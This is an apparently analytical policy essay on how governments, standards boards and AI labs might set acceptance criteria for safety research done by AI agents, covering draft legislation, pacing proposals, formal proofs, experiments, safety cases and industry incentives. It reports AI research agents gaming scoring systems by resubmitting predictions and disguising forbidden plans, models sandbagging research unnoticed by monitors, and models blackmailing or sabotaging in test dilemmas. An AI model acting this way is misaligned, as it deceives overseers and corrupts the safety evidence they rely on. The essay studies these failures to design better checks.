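An airliner can't fly until its manufacturer has shown that it meets the rules. Anthropic's draft bill, which it pitched to members of Congress this autumn, would put the burden of proof on the government instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

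This difference would matter a lot for AI-generated safety work. Suppose a lab's only evidence that its model won't sabotage users is an unreplicated study by its own AI agents. Under an aviation-style rule, the agency could refuse to count the study and keep the model off the market. Under Anthropic's draft, the agency would need to show imminent danger, and a lack of good evidence would probably not be enough.

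A rival Senate draft might address weak evidence through the courts. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Someone harmed by a model might then argue that no reasonable developer would have relied on an unreplicated study. But a court would usually hear this argument only after the harm.

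### The waiting period

By the end of November, Amodei wanted more than the draft bill provided. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. The right-hand column below is an inference about what each could mean for AI-generated safety work.

| Principle | What the law would require | Possible use for AI-generated safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally | The lab assesses a research agent before relying on its research |
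| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties; the government may block releases, internal use and training | Testers ignore AI-written evidence that they cannot reproduce |
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly employee-like access to safety practices and risk controls | Evaluators watch staff decide whether to accept an agent's results |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model may help improve later ones | Checkers study the new model before it does much research |
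| Pacing the frontier | Limits on the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry | The lab needs sound safety evidence before it may go further |

For the last of these, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to a cap on computing power, according to Parekh, a former Goldman Sachs analyst who writes about AI. A model could pass a threshold only if its safety and security had improved to match. Some of the evidence for that improvement would probably come from AI, so the agency running the scheme would need a criterion for accepting it.

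The speed limit applies most directly to AI-generated research. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted one of only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to investor pressure to keep releasing models. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Anthropic's wait covers only research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the new model immediately.

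That exemption gives safety researchers the best tool first, which may help them find problems while there is still time to fix them. But the model also does safety research during the weeks when people know least about it. Studying its own honesty would be one of the worst tasks to give it if it had a hidden goal.

Safety research can also be hard to distinguish from capabilities research. Anthropic treats its April trial of using a weak model to train a stronger one as safety research, but a good method could also make later models more capable. A lab that classified its own projects would have an obvious reason to label this one safety research.

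Critics have mostly attacked the length of the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because labs would keep researching with their previous best model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate the 14-day offer is, and thinks the labs should stop altogether.

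If the previous model is only slightly worse, though, the exemption for safety work has little value. A lab could keep using the older model, which people have studied for months, and have it help examine the new one. Safety research would slow down a little, but fewer results would come from a model that nobody had checked.

A legally required wait also gives checkers time but doesn't define what they should look for. At about 50 flagged transcripts a week, Anthropic's human reviewers would review 100 in 14 days, or roughly 430 to 640 in 60 to 90 days. Unless the law also set a criterion, the lab could start using the model on the last day regardless of what the transcripts contained.

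The embedded evaluators would be well placed to apply such a criterion. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wanted them to assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. This was a fair criticism of the September plan, in which Anthropic's participation was voluntary. The November version partly answers it by making access compulsory and letting the government block training. An evaluator who saw staff approving AI-written monitors without reading them could then report it to officials with the power to act.

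### Would the rules mostly help Anthropic?

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that it was using talk of danger to get rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that it had supported exempting smaller developers from California's transparency law, SB 53. Axios reported similar fears about the plans of all three leading labs, which already have the lawyers and technical staff to get through a complicated certification process.

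Karpf distrusts Amodei for almost the opposite reason. He agrees that competition makes the risks worse and that regulation can change companies' incentives. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) he points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down and preparing to sell shares to the public. He concludes that the industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Both Sacks's and Karpf's criticisms are reasons to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but only Karpf's is also a reason to have rules.

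Self-interest cannot explain all the support for binding standards. The 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate do not sell frontier models, and they asked for more than Anthropic's draft bill offers. Anthropic would also bear some of the burden of its own proposals. It says it has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, when a few months can separate the leading developers. But a company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer the version that suits it best. Anthropic could meet an expensive replication requirement more easily than a start-up could, so an agency would need to let smaller firms share or hire replication teams.

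Companies other than Anthropic have shown limited enthusiasm for Dario Amodei's proposals, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto whatever Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more optimistic and thought some Republicans might cooperate.

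### Access, pay and the White House

Supporters of industry standards doubt that outsiders can get enough access to the labs or hire enough experts. A law could solve much of the access problem by requiring labs to hand over evidence, including the kind that METR now sees only with Anthropic's agreement.

Outsiders have also done useful work under voluntary arrangements. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, mentions that METR had access to unreleased models from four labs at once for a month this spring. The UK's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak, and published the result. Both cases involved finished models, and reviewing months of research would take more people.

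Hiring a hundred good AI engineers would cost $100 million a year at Thomas's estimate of $1 million each. That is slightly less than INPO's budget, but Congress rarely lets an agency pay such salaries. Amodei's plan avoids this problem by letting private bodies do the testing and having a smaller government staff inspect them. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. Sharing the work would help each country make better use of the few experts it can hire.

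A government can also act faster than it normally makes rules. The FAA can ground a type of aircraft immediately when it finds a dangerous fault. Congress could give an AI agency a similar power to suspend reliance on a research method, and the agency could then write a permanent rule at the usual speed.

Political interference is harder to deal with. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Gadinis thinks a new AI agency would therefore do what the president wanted, however carefully Congress designed it.

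The government's existing testing centre gives some support to this worry. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News in November, said that officials at CAISSI, as the Commerce Department's centre is now called, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the department. The new arrangement would make it harder for labs and the public to tell whether politics had affected a test result, though it does not prove that anyone changed one.

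Amodei would restrict political influence by limiting the agency to named dangers and making it follow a defined procedure, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Courts could then review its decisions. This would protect a lab whose model the agency had blocked, because the lab would know about the decision and could afford to sue. It would do less to stop the agency from quietly accepting weak safety evidence because the White House wanted a model released. Few outsiders would see that evidence or be able to challenge it in court.

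### Leaving room for the states

States could provide some protection against a compliant federal agency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei says federal law should mostly set a floor that states can exceed. That position is in tension with Anthropic's October draft, which would have overridden some state laws. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi in earlier sections) supports the floor and would allow at most a narrow exception for matters federal law already covers.

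OpenAI's "reverse federalism" plan, as Pielemeier and colleagues describe it, would have states legislate first, as a bridge to a national standard. They report that OpenAI wants every state law to include a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. The company would reserve national security and highly technical review for the federal government. It wants the Commerce Department's centre to become the main testing body, but does not say whether the centre should be able to stop a release.

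Under this division, states could find out whether a lab had hired an auditor and followed its own framework. Judging whether an AI agent's study was good enough to support a release would probably count as highly technical review, so it would go to the centre that now reports informally to the White House. States could not provide much of a check without technical staff of their own or an independent body whose standard they could adopt.

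OpenAI's position on who should enforce limits is also still vague. On the day Amodei published his five principles, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called in an essay for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Parekh notes that the essay included no role for government and no means of enforcement.

### Private boards that the labs do not run

Gadinis wants a private board to write the standard and auditors to check that the labs follow it. He thinks the labs have already built much of what a regulator would require. They publish safety frameworks and let outsiders test some models before release, and Microsoft has an internal office that has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019. But no independent party confirms that the labs carried out these procedures as described. OpenAI's non-profit board was meant to restrain its chief executive, and Gadinis considers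 its failure proof that a well-designed structure is not enough.

His model is accounting. In 1973 the profession's own organisations set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for 25 years it was effectively a club. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless it changed. In 2001 it became a board of full-time members who gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has had a veto over who sits on the board, but no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards.

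For AI-generated safety work, a board outside the industry could require labs to disclose every experiment their agents tried and to have another company's model search each important study for errors. An auditor would check the records. The president could not fire the board's members, and members with no stake in a lab could weigh the public's losses more fairly than a committee of lab employees could.

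The accounting board took 28 years to become independent, which is far too slow for AI. Its American counterpart, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, is a better precedent in this respect because it was independent of the accounting profession's main association when it opened in 1973. American companies follow its standards largely because the SEC requires listed companies to. Gadinis's board would likewise need a law, a large customer or an insurer to require its standard, because a lab could otherwise ignore it.

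A standards board that is independent of the president can still face political pressure. In March 2009, during the financial crisis, members of Congress threatened to act if the Financial Accounting Standards Board did not relax its rules on valuing banks' assets. The board relaxed them three weeks later. A board that sets AI standards might face similar pressure if its standard delayed a model that the government wanted for national security.

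California has been moving towards independent verification. SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would originally have let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices. A certified developer would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by its models. This would have given labs a strong reason to seek certification, and a verifier could have required sound checks on AI-generated research before certifying them. But if the verifier made a mistake, injured people might lose cases they should have won. Amodei says that complying with safety rules should not protect a company from liability.

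Verifiers also need a standard to check against. Gadinis wrote in mid-September that California had just registered its inspectors, and asked what standard they should use. If each inspector wrote its own, labs could look for the one with the easiest standard. A common standard from an independent board would make that harder, though it would not settle who should choose and pay the inspectors.

### How Europe divides the work

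The European Union combines public rules with private technical standards. Its AI Act states in general terms what "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must achieve. The European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Once the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following it meets the corresponding parts of the law. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method is good enough.

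The EU's AI Act lets specialists write the technical details while elected governments decide what the rules are for. Industry still takes part, because companies supply many of the specialists on the standards committees. The committees missed their April 2025 deadline for the standards, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the standards weren't ready.

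The EU moved faster on general-purpose models by having independent experts lead the drafting of a code of practice. They took comments from companies, academics and campaigners, and finished in July 2025 after less than a year. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance another way.

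The code comes fairly close to an acceptance criterion for AI-generated safety work. It calls for developers of the riskiest models to run evaluations that are scientifically rigorous and that others could reproduce. This requirement is not specifically about AI-written tests, but it would apply to any that a developer used to meet the code. A lab could not satisfy it merely by showing that its AI agents had followed the usual procedure.

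The AI Act also lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when private standards are late or inadequate. An American law could similarly give an independent board a year to write a criterion for AI-generated evidence, and let an agency write one if the board failed. The threat would work only if the agency had enough experts to carry it out, so the government would still need to hire them even with a private board.

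## Can acceptance criteria for AI-generated safety work be written and checked?

The proposals for setting acceptance criteria all assume that someone can state a condition for accepting AI-generated safety work and then check whether a piece of work meets it. This is realistic for proofs and many experiments, but nobody has yet shown how to do it for arguments that a model is safe. A consortium, a supervised SRO and an independent board would all face this difficulty, as would an agency that had to write the criterion because the board missed its deadline.

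### Proofs

In October 2026 Anthropic and a company called Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked security proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to find ones that make it crash. Even a 20-byte input has about 10⁴⁸ possible values, so a fuzz test can try only some of them, while a proof can cover them all.

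Few projects had tried formal verification before because it took experts so long. They needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a small operating system. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

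The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers build into their code). This result holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

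People can trust these proofs without trusting Claude. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025) that the proof checker is a small program that experts have verified, so an invalid proof is very unlikely to get past it.

People still have to decide whether Claude proved the right property. A decompression library that returned the wrong file every time would satisfy this property, provided it exited normally. The guarantee also doesn't cover larger inputs, other ways of calling the library, or a real processor that behaves differently from the modeled one. Kleppmann expects writing the specification, the formal statement of what the software should do, to become the hard part of verification, though he thinks this is much quicker than writing a proof by hand.

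A computer can also check the statement of a famous theorem. A team of Claude agents took just under two weeks to write a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a separate program confirmed that the theorem they had proved matched the version in Mathlib, the standard library of formal mathematics. This worked because mathematicians had already agreed on what the theorem says. AI safety has no library of agreed statements, and nobody has a formal definition of honesty that applies to a large language model.

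Reviewers could test a specification by deliberately breaking the software. For the earlier example of a filter that should never let a secret file out, a reviewer could make 20 altered copies, each of which leaks a file in a different way, and ask Claude to prove the same theorem about each copy. If the proof checker accepts any of those proofs, the theorem does not rule out that leak. An acceptance criterion could require this test, a list of the proof's assumptions, and a plain-language explanation of the theorem by someone who did not work on it. Such a criterion would suit filters, permission systems and other ordinary software around a model, but most safety research concerns the model itself.

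### Experiments

Anthropic's April trial gave its Claude agents a clear numerical target. A weak model labelled training examples, often wrongly, and the agents had to find the best way to train a stronger model on those labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of the trial, scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

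The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.75. The agents took five days and about $18,000 to reach a PGR of 0.97, while the human researchers had spent their week tuning four existing methods.

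The agents also cheated. They could not see the correct answers to the test, but they could submit predictions to a scoring service as often as they liked. For each of the five questions they were least sure of, they changed that answer, resubmitted the rest unchanged, and checked whether the score went up. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On a coding task, they got the answers by running the programs they were supposed to judge, without using either model.

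None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers blocked the old ones. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of research.

Some shortcuts passed the tests meant to expose them. On maths problems, the agents found that the most common answer was often correct. Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also scored well on test questions that were harder or came from other sources. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. They applied two methods that the agents had developed on chat data to maths and coding, and one worked on both while the other worked only on maths.

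Anthropic's August experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour had much better defences. The agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could not extract the correct answers one by one. The operating system blocked their access to the held-out data. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing its method, and it could not change the paper after seeing the results. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed.

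The scoring also made it hard to do well by fixing only part of the problem. For each kind of misbehaviour, the agents had to improve the geometric mean of their results on three to five benchmarks. Suppose a method closes 80% of the safety gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

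Even so, the monitor caught agents cheating in 39 runs. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan (some runs involved more than one trick). *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports that only the lucky resubmissions worked, and that just one of them reached the top three on its leaderboard.

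Luck can inflate results even when agents are honest. The best method for each kind of misbehaviour had the highest score of roughly 150. If all 150 were equally good and their scores had a random error of about 3 percentage points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. A fresh test removes this bias only if nobody uses it to choose the winner. Anthropic used its held-out benchmark to choose which methods to take forward, then tested those methods with Petri, an automated auditing tool it had not used to choose them. The methods still beat the untrained models on almost every kind of misbehaviour.

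Twenty-eight safety researchers submitted ideas for seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, and on average the agents overtook the best human idea in 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 Anthropic paid its human participants. At those prices, a lab will soon have far more results than its staff can rerun, so the checks have to take little staff time.

How far the results generalise is less certain. The blog version of the study, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, while the paper's title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title is better, because when the agents worked towards only one benchmark, their methods did not carry over to other tests. Even a problem with one good benchmark may therefore not be ready for automated research.

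The study also included a trial closer to what labs may want to do next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had been working to improve Petri results, so a good Petri score is weaker evidence here than in the smaller experiments.

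*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a score improving more than the model. People led the study, but an AI researcher could easily make the same mistake. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people or sabotaging research in invented ethical dilemmas. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in dilemmas like those in the test, which reduced its rate of bad behaviour on the test from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced the rate to about 3%.

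Yet training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. They got an equally good test score by training on conversations in which a user asked the model for advice on a dilemma. This method needed a small fraction of the data and produced a model that also did better in an audit. An acceptance criterion based only on the original test would have rated the two methods about equally. Training data that passes a safety screen can also make a model misaligned.

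The agents in Anthropic's trials cheated to get higher scores. An agent that sabotaged its safety research might be harder to catch, because bad research often looks like an honest mistake. In *Automated Researchers Can Subtly Sandbag* (2025), Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude models to do deliberately poor research and found that the models could do so without simple AI monitors noticing.

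### Safety cases and trust in AI judgement

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore oil operators have had to write them since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. For AI, the main claim might be that a model used inside a lab will not sabotage the lab's research. This could depend on three further claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a monitor would catch serious sabotage, that the model cannot tell when the monitor is running, and that staff would respond to an alarm in time.

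A criterion can require a lab to set out its claims, show which ones depend on others, and cite evidence for each. Checking that the lab has done this is fairly easy, but deciding whether the evidence is strong enough is much harder, partly because the answer depends on how the claims are related.

Suppose a safety case has four claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the case needs all four and their errors are independent, it has an 81% chance of holding. If any one claim is enough, the case is much stronger, unless the claims share an assumption that could make them all false together, like the ten papers in the earlier example. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using Bayesian belief networks, diagrams from safety-case research that assign probabilities to these connections. They expect many of the connections to be unknown, however, and someone still has to estimate the probabilities.

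They identify another judgement that a criterion cannot easily replace, which is how much indirect tests reveal about a very capable model. Nobody can safely give such a model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so researchers have to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. If the new model will also do safety research, the safety case has to show that people will be able to check that research too.

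In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two ways to decide whether to rely on an AI's research. People can evaluate the output, perhaps with help from other AIs, or they can evaluate the process that produced it, by studying how the AI behaves on other tasks and what happens inside it. Most real evaluation uses both. Carlsmith doubts that AI help can make everyone a competent judge of everything, and gives the example of ordinary online workers evaluating new string theory work.

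Carlsmith sees a lot of promise in first having AI systems do huge amounts of empirical work on better ways to evaluate research. People could then use those methods on work that is harder to judge. This approach depends on the AI making an honest effort, because a scheming model could do well on every task that people can check and sabotage only the tasks they can't.

Evaluating the process would turn an acceptance criterion into something like a licence. The lab would thoroughly test an AI that does research, then rely on much of its work without checking each result. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer considers when that might be reasonable. He compares the AI with the human experts it would replace, so it would not have to be perfect. That seems fair, since human researchers make mistakes too. But a lab might replace hundreds of people with copies of one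 model, so the licence would have to account for the risk that all the copies make the same mistake.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is more confident that people can judge the work directly. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that humans can leave aligning a superintelligence to a model, provided it is as good as they are at alignment research and they trust it more than themselves to do it well. Human experts should be able to understand what such a model is doing because it would be working in their own field.

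Anthropic's April trial gives Leike some support. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise those methods themselves. They expect this to change if developers reward AI agents only for results, because the agents' methods could become harder to understand.

Experts can also defer to an AI without realising it. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 50 professional analysts did a statistical analysis with Claude's help. At each important decision, the experimenters randomly chose which of two defensible options Claude would favour. The analysts mostly chose the option Claude favoured, and few of them later named Claude as a reason for their choice. Because both options were defensible, this does not show that the analysts would have accepted a clear error. But a safety case may contain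 dozens of such choices, and an AI could push all of them in the same direction.

Leike is probably right that experts can read and judge a single training method. His argument is weaker for an overall safety case, which might draw on thousands of experiments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in a collection of research papers and measuring how many the reviewers find with AI assistance, and giving an AI research problems that people solved too recently for it to have seen the answers. Trials like these could show how often bad arguments meet a proposed criterion. Without them, a standards body can require safety cases to be clear and complete, but it won't know how often the ones it accepts are wrong.

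### The dispute over perplexity

In November, OpenAI proposed a common measure of model capability, which should be easier to assess than a safety case. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that labs use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to inform shared safety standards. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman adopted it as the measure for their proposed limits on AI. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December.

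A language model works through a text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 1/4. Perplexity is the inverse of this mean, so here it is 4. The model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 here and lower for better models.

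OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that this loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems. Those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants labs to agree on limits they would not cross until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached a specific milestone.

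Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own figures. Anthropic finds loss useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. But loss does not measure what the model gains in the next stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for good results. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a broader index of capability.

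A limit on loss would therefore give labs a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight models (which anyone can download) with the same perplexity, capability still improved 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading labs' models follow the same pattern, a limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that they do, especially if a limit made labs work harder on everything else.

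The labs' loss figures are not comparable either, because each lab tests its models on its own code. A lab with repetitive code will get a lower loss, since repetition is easy to predict. The average loss also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one divides the file into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.125. Labs could fix both problems by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and testing on the same hidden set of files. They would then need someone to keep the files secret and make sure that no lab trained on them.

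Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. This is a sensible compromise. A limit could apply once a lab passed either a loss threshold or a score on a range of difficult tasks, so the lab could not avoid it simply by moving its effort to reinforcement learning.

Pachocki's milestone connects the two labs' disagreement over perplexity to AI-generated safety work, though this connection is an inference, and perplexity itself doesn't show whether such work is correct. Before crossing a limit, a lab would have to show that its monitoring was good enough, and AI agents would probably produce some of the evidence. The labs disagree about how to use perplexity even though both have measured it for years. They will find it harder to agree on what counts as adequate monitoring, for which they have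 no established measure.

### A specimen set of criteria

Below are five example criteria for AI-generated experiments, based on the problems researchers have found so far. No lab or standards body has adopted them as a set. A lab would have to meet all five before relying on a result to release a model.

| Criterion | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Replication.** A second team, using its own code and another company's AI, gets at least 80% of the reported effect | Coding errors, lucky runs and invented results | Mistakes that both teams make, such as trusting the same bad benchmark |
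| **Held-out tests.** The result holds on tests that the lab and its agents have never seen, and the lab gets only one score | Extracted answers and methods that work on only one benchmark | Behaviour that the tests don't cover, and models that behave well only when they recognise a test |
| **Disclosure of failed runs.** The lab lists every attempt, and agents describe each method before they see its results | Reporting the best of many attempts, and explanations invented afterwards | Attempts that someone kept out of the records |
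| **Human review of a random sample.** People read 50 randomly chosen items in full | Common faults, including kinds that automated monitors do not look for | Rare faults, and faults that people do not recognise |
| **Provenance.** Secure records show which models, instructions, data and code produced and checked each result | A model checking its own work, and code that changed after approval | Bad research with accurate records |

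These criteria would have prevented or exposed much of the cheating in Anthropic's experiments. An agent can't work out the answers by resubmitting its predictions if it gets only one score. If the lab has to list every attempt, a reader can see that an agent submitted the same model 20 times. Held-out tests would also have exposed the weakness in training on cases like the test, but only if they resembled the separate audits that Kutasov and colleagues used, because more dilemmas of the same kind would have produced another good score.

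The other checks depend on provenance records, although these records don't show that a result is right. Without them, nobody can tell whether the second team used a different AI. If a lab later discovers that one of its research agents was unreliable, it can also use the records to find every result that agent produced or checked.

The 80% in the replication criterion is arbitrary. A higher figure would reject more sound results because of random variation, while a lower one would accept more exaggerated results. A standards body could choose the figure by testing the criterion on past experiments whose results later proved right or wrong. It could also require less replication for minor decisions, since replicating everything would use up much of the time that automated research saves.

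The list would need changes for other kinds of work. For proofs, running the checker would replace replication, and people would have to read every theorem instead of a sample. For a safety case, a second team could write its own case from the same evidence before reading the first. Any large difference between the two would show reviewers where the conclusion depends on judgement.

The sample of 50 could well miss a low rate of faults. Suppose 2% of a large collection of AI-generated results are faulty, close to the 2.4% of runs in which Anthropic's monitor found cheating in August. Each randomly chosen result has a 98% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 50 are sound is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Reviewers would need a sample of 149 to raise the chance of including at least one faulty result from about 64% to 95%.

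This assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they notice only half, their chance of finding at least one in a sample of 50 drops to 39%, and they would need to read 299 results for a 95% chance. Because experts tend to follow an AI's lead, reviewers should write down their own conclusions before they see the agent's.

Finding no faults in 50 results would not show that faults are rare. Even if reviewers never miss a fault, they could be 95% confident only that less than about 6% of the whole collection is faulty. That estimate also requires a random sample, and the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's staff review each week are selected by automated filters. Filtering is a good way to find problems, but reviewing the selected transcripts can't show how many problems the filters miss.

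Random samples are least useful for catching rare but serious faults. If one result in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including a faulty one. An AI that sabotaged a single important experiment would usually go undetected. Reviewers should therefore read every result that a release depends on heavily, and use random samples for the rest.

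## Will a voluntary industry body hold its members to a costly standard?

Reading every result that a release depends on takes a lot of skilled work, and a lab that skips it can release its model sooner. Supporters of a voluntary body expect the labs to hold one another to a standard that requires this work, because a disaster at one lab would hurt them all. Critics reply that each lab gains by skipping the work while its rivals do it, and that a body without legal power cannot stop a lab from doing so.

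No industry body has yet policed AI-generated safety work, so we can only infer an answer from other cases, such as the chemical industry's decades of self-regulation and the voluntary promises AI labs have made about their models since 2023.

### The temptation to accept more risk

The earlier rule for accepting work can illustrate the disagreement once it includes the share of the loss that the lab bears, though nobody has measured the quantities in it. Let *p* be the probability that a piece of AI-generated safety work is faulty, *B* the lab's benefit from relying on it if it is sound, *L* the total loss if it is faulty, and *s* the lab's share of that loss. The lab does best to accept the work when

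*p* < *B* / (*B* + *sL*)

Suppose *B* is 1 and *L* is 99. A lab that bears the whole loss will accept only work with less than a 1% chance of a fault. The limit rises to about 2% if the lab bears half the loss, and to about 9% if it bears a tenth.

An industry body should have a larger *s* than any one lab, because its members share some of the damage from one another's disasters, as nuclear operators do. Lenox (2004) argues more generally, in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, that a whole industry often suffers when it fails to regulate itself. Suppose the lab at fault bears 10% of the loss and its rivals together bear another 15%. A body acting for all of them would count 25% of the loss and set the limit at 3.9%.

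The other 75% of the loss would still fall on the public, and no member has a financial reason to count it. For work at the 3.9% limit, the industry as a whole would expect to break even, while the public would expect to lose three times as much as the lab expected to gain.

The members also have to keep to the limit once they have agreed on it. A lab that relies on a result with a 6% chance of a fault expects to gain 0.94 and lose 0.59, so it comes out 0.35 ahead, but its rivals expect to lose 0.89 between them. Each lab would therefore like the others to reject such work while it keeps using its own. If the body catches one breach in four, it needs a penalty of about 1.4 to remove the temptation, which is more than the work was worth to the lab. A leading lab would probably lose less than that if it were expelled from the Frontier Model Forum.

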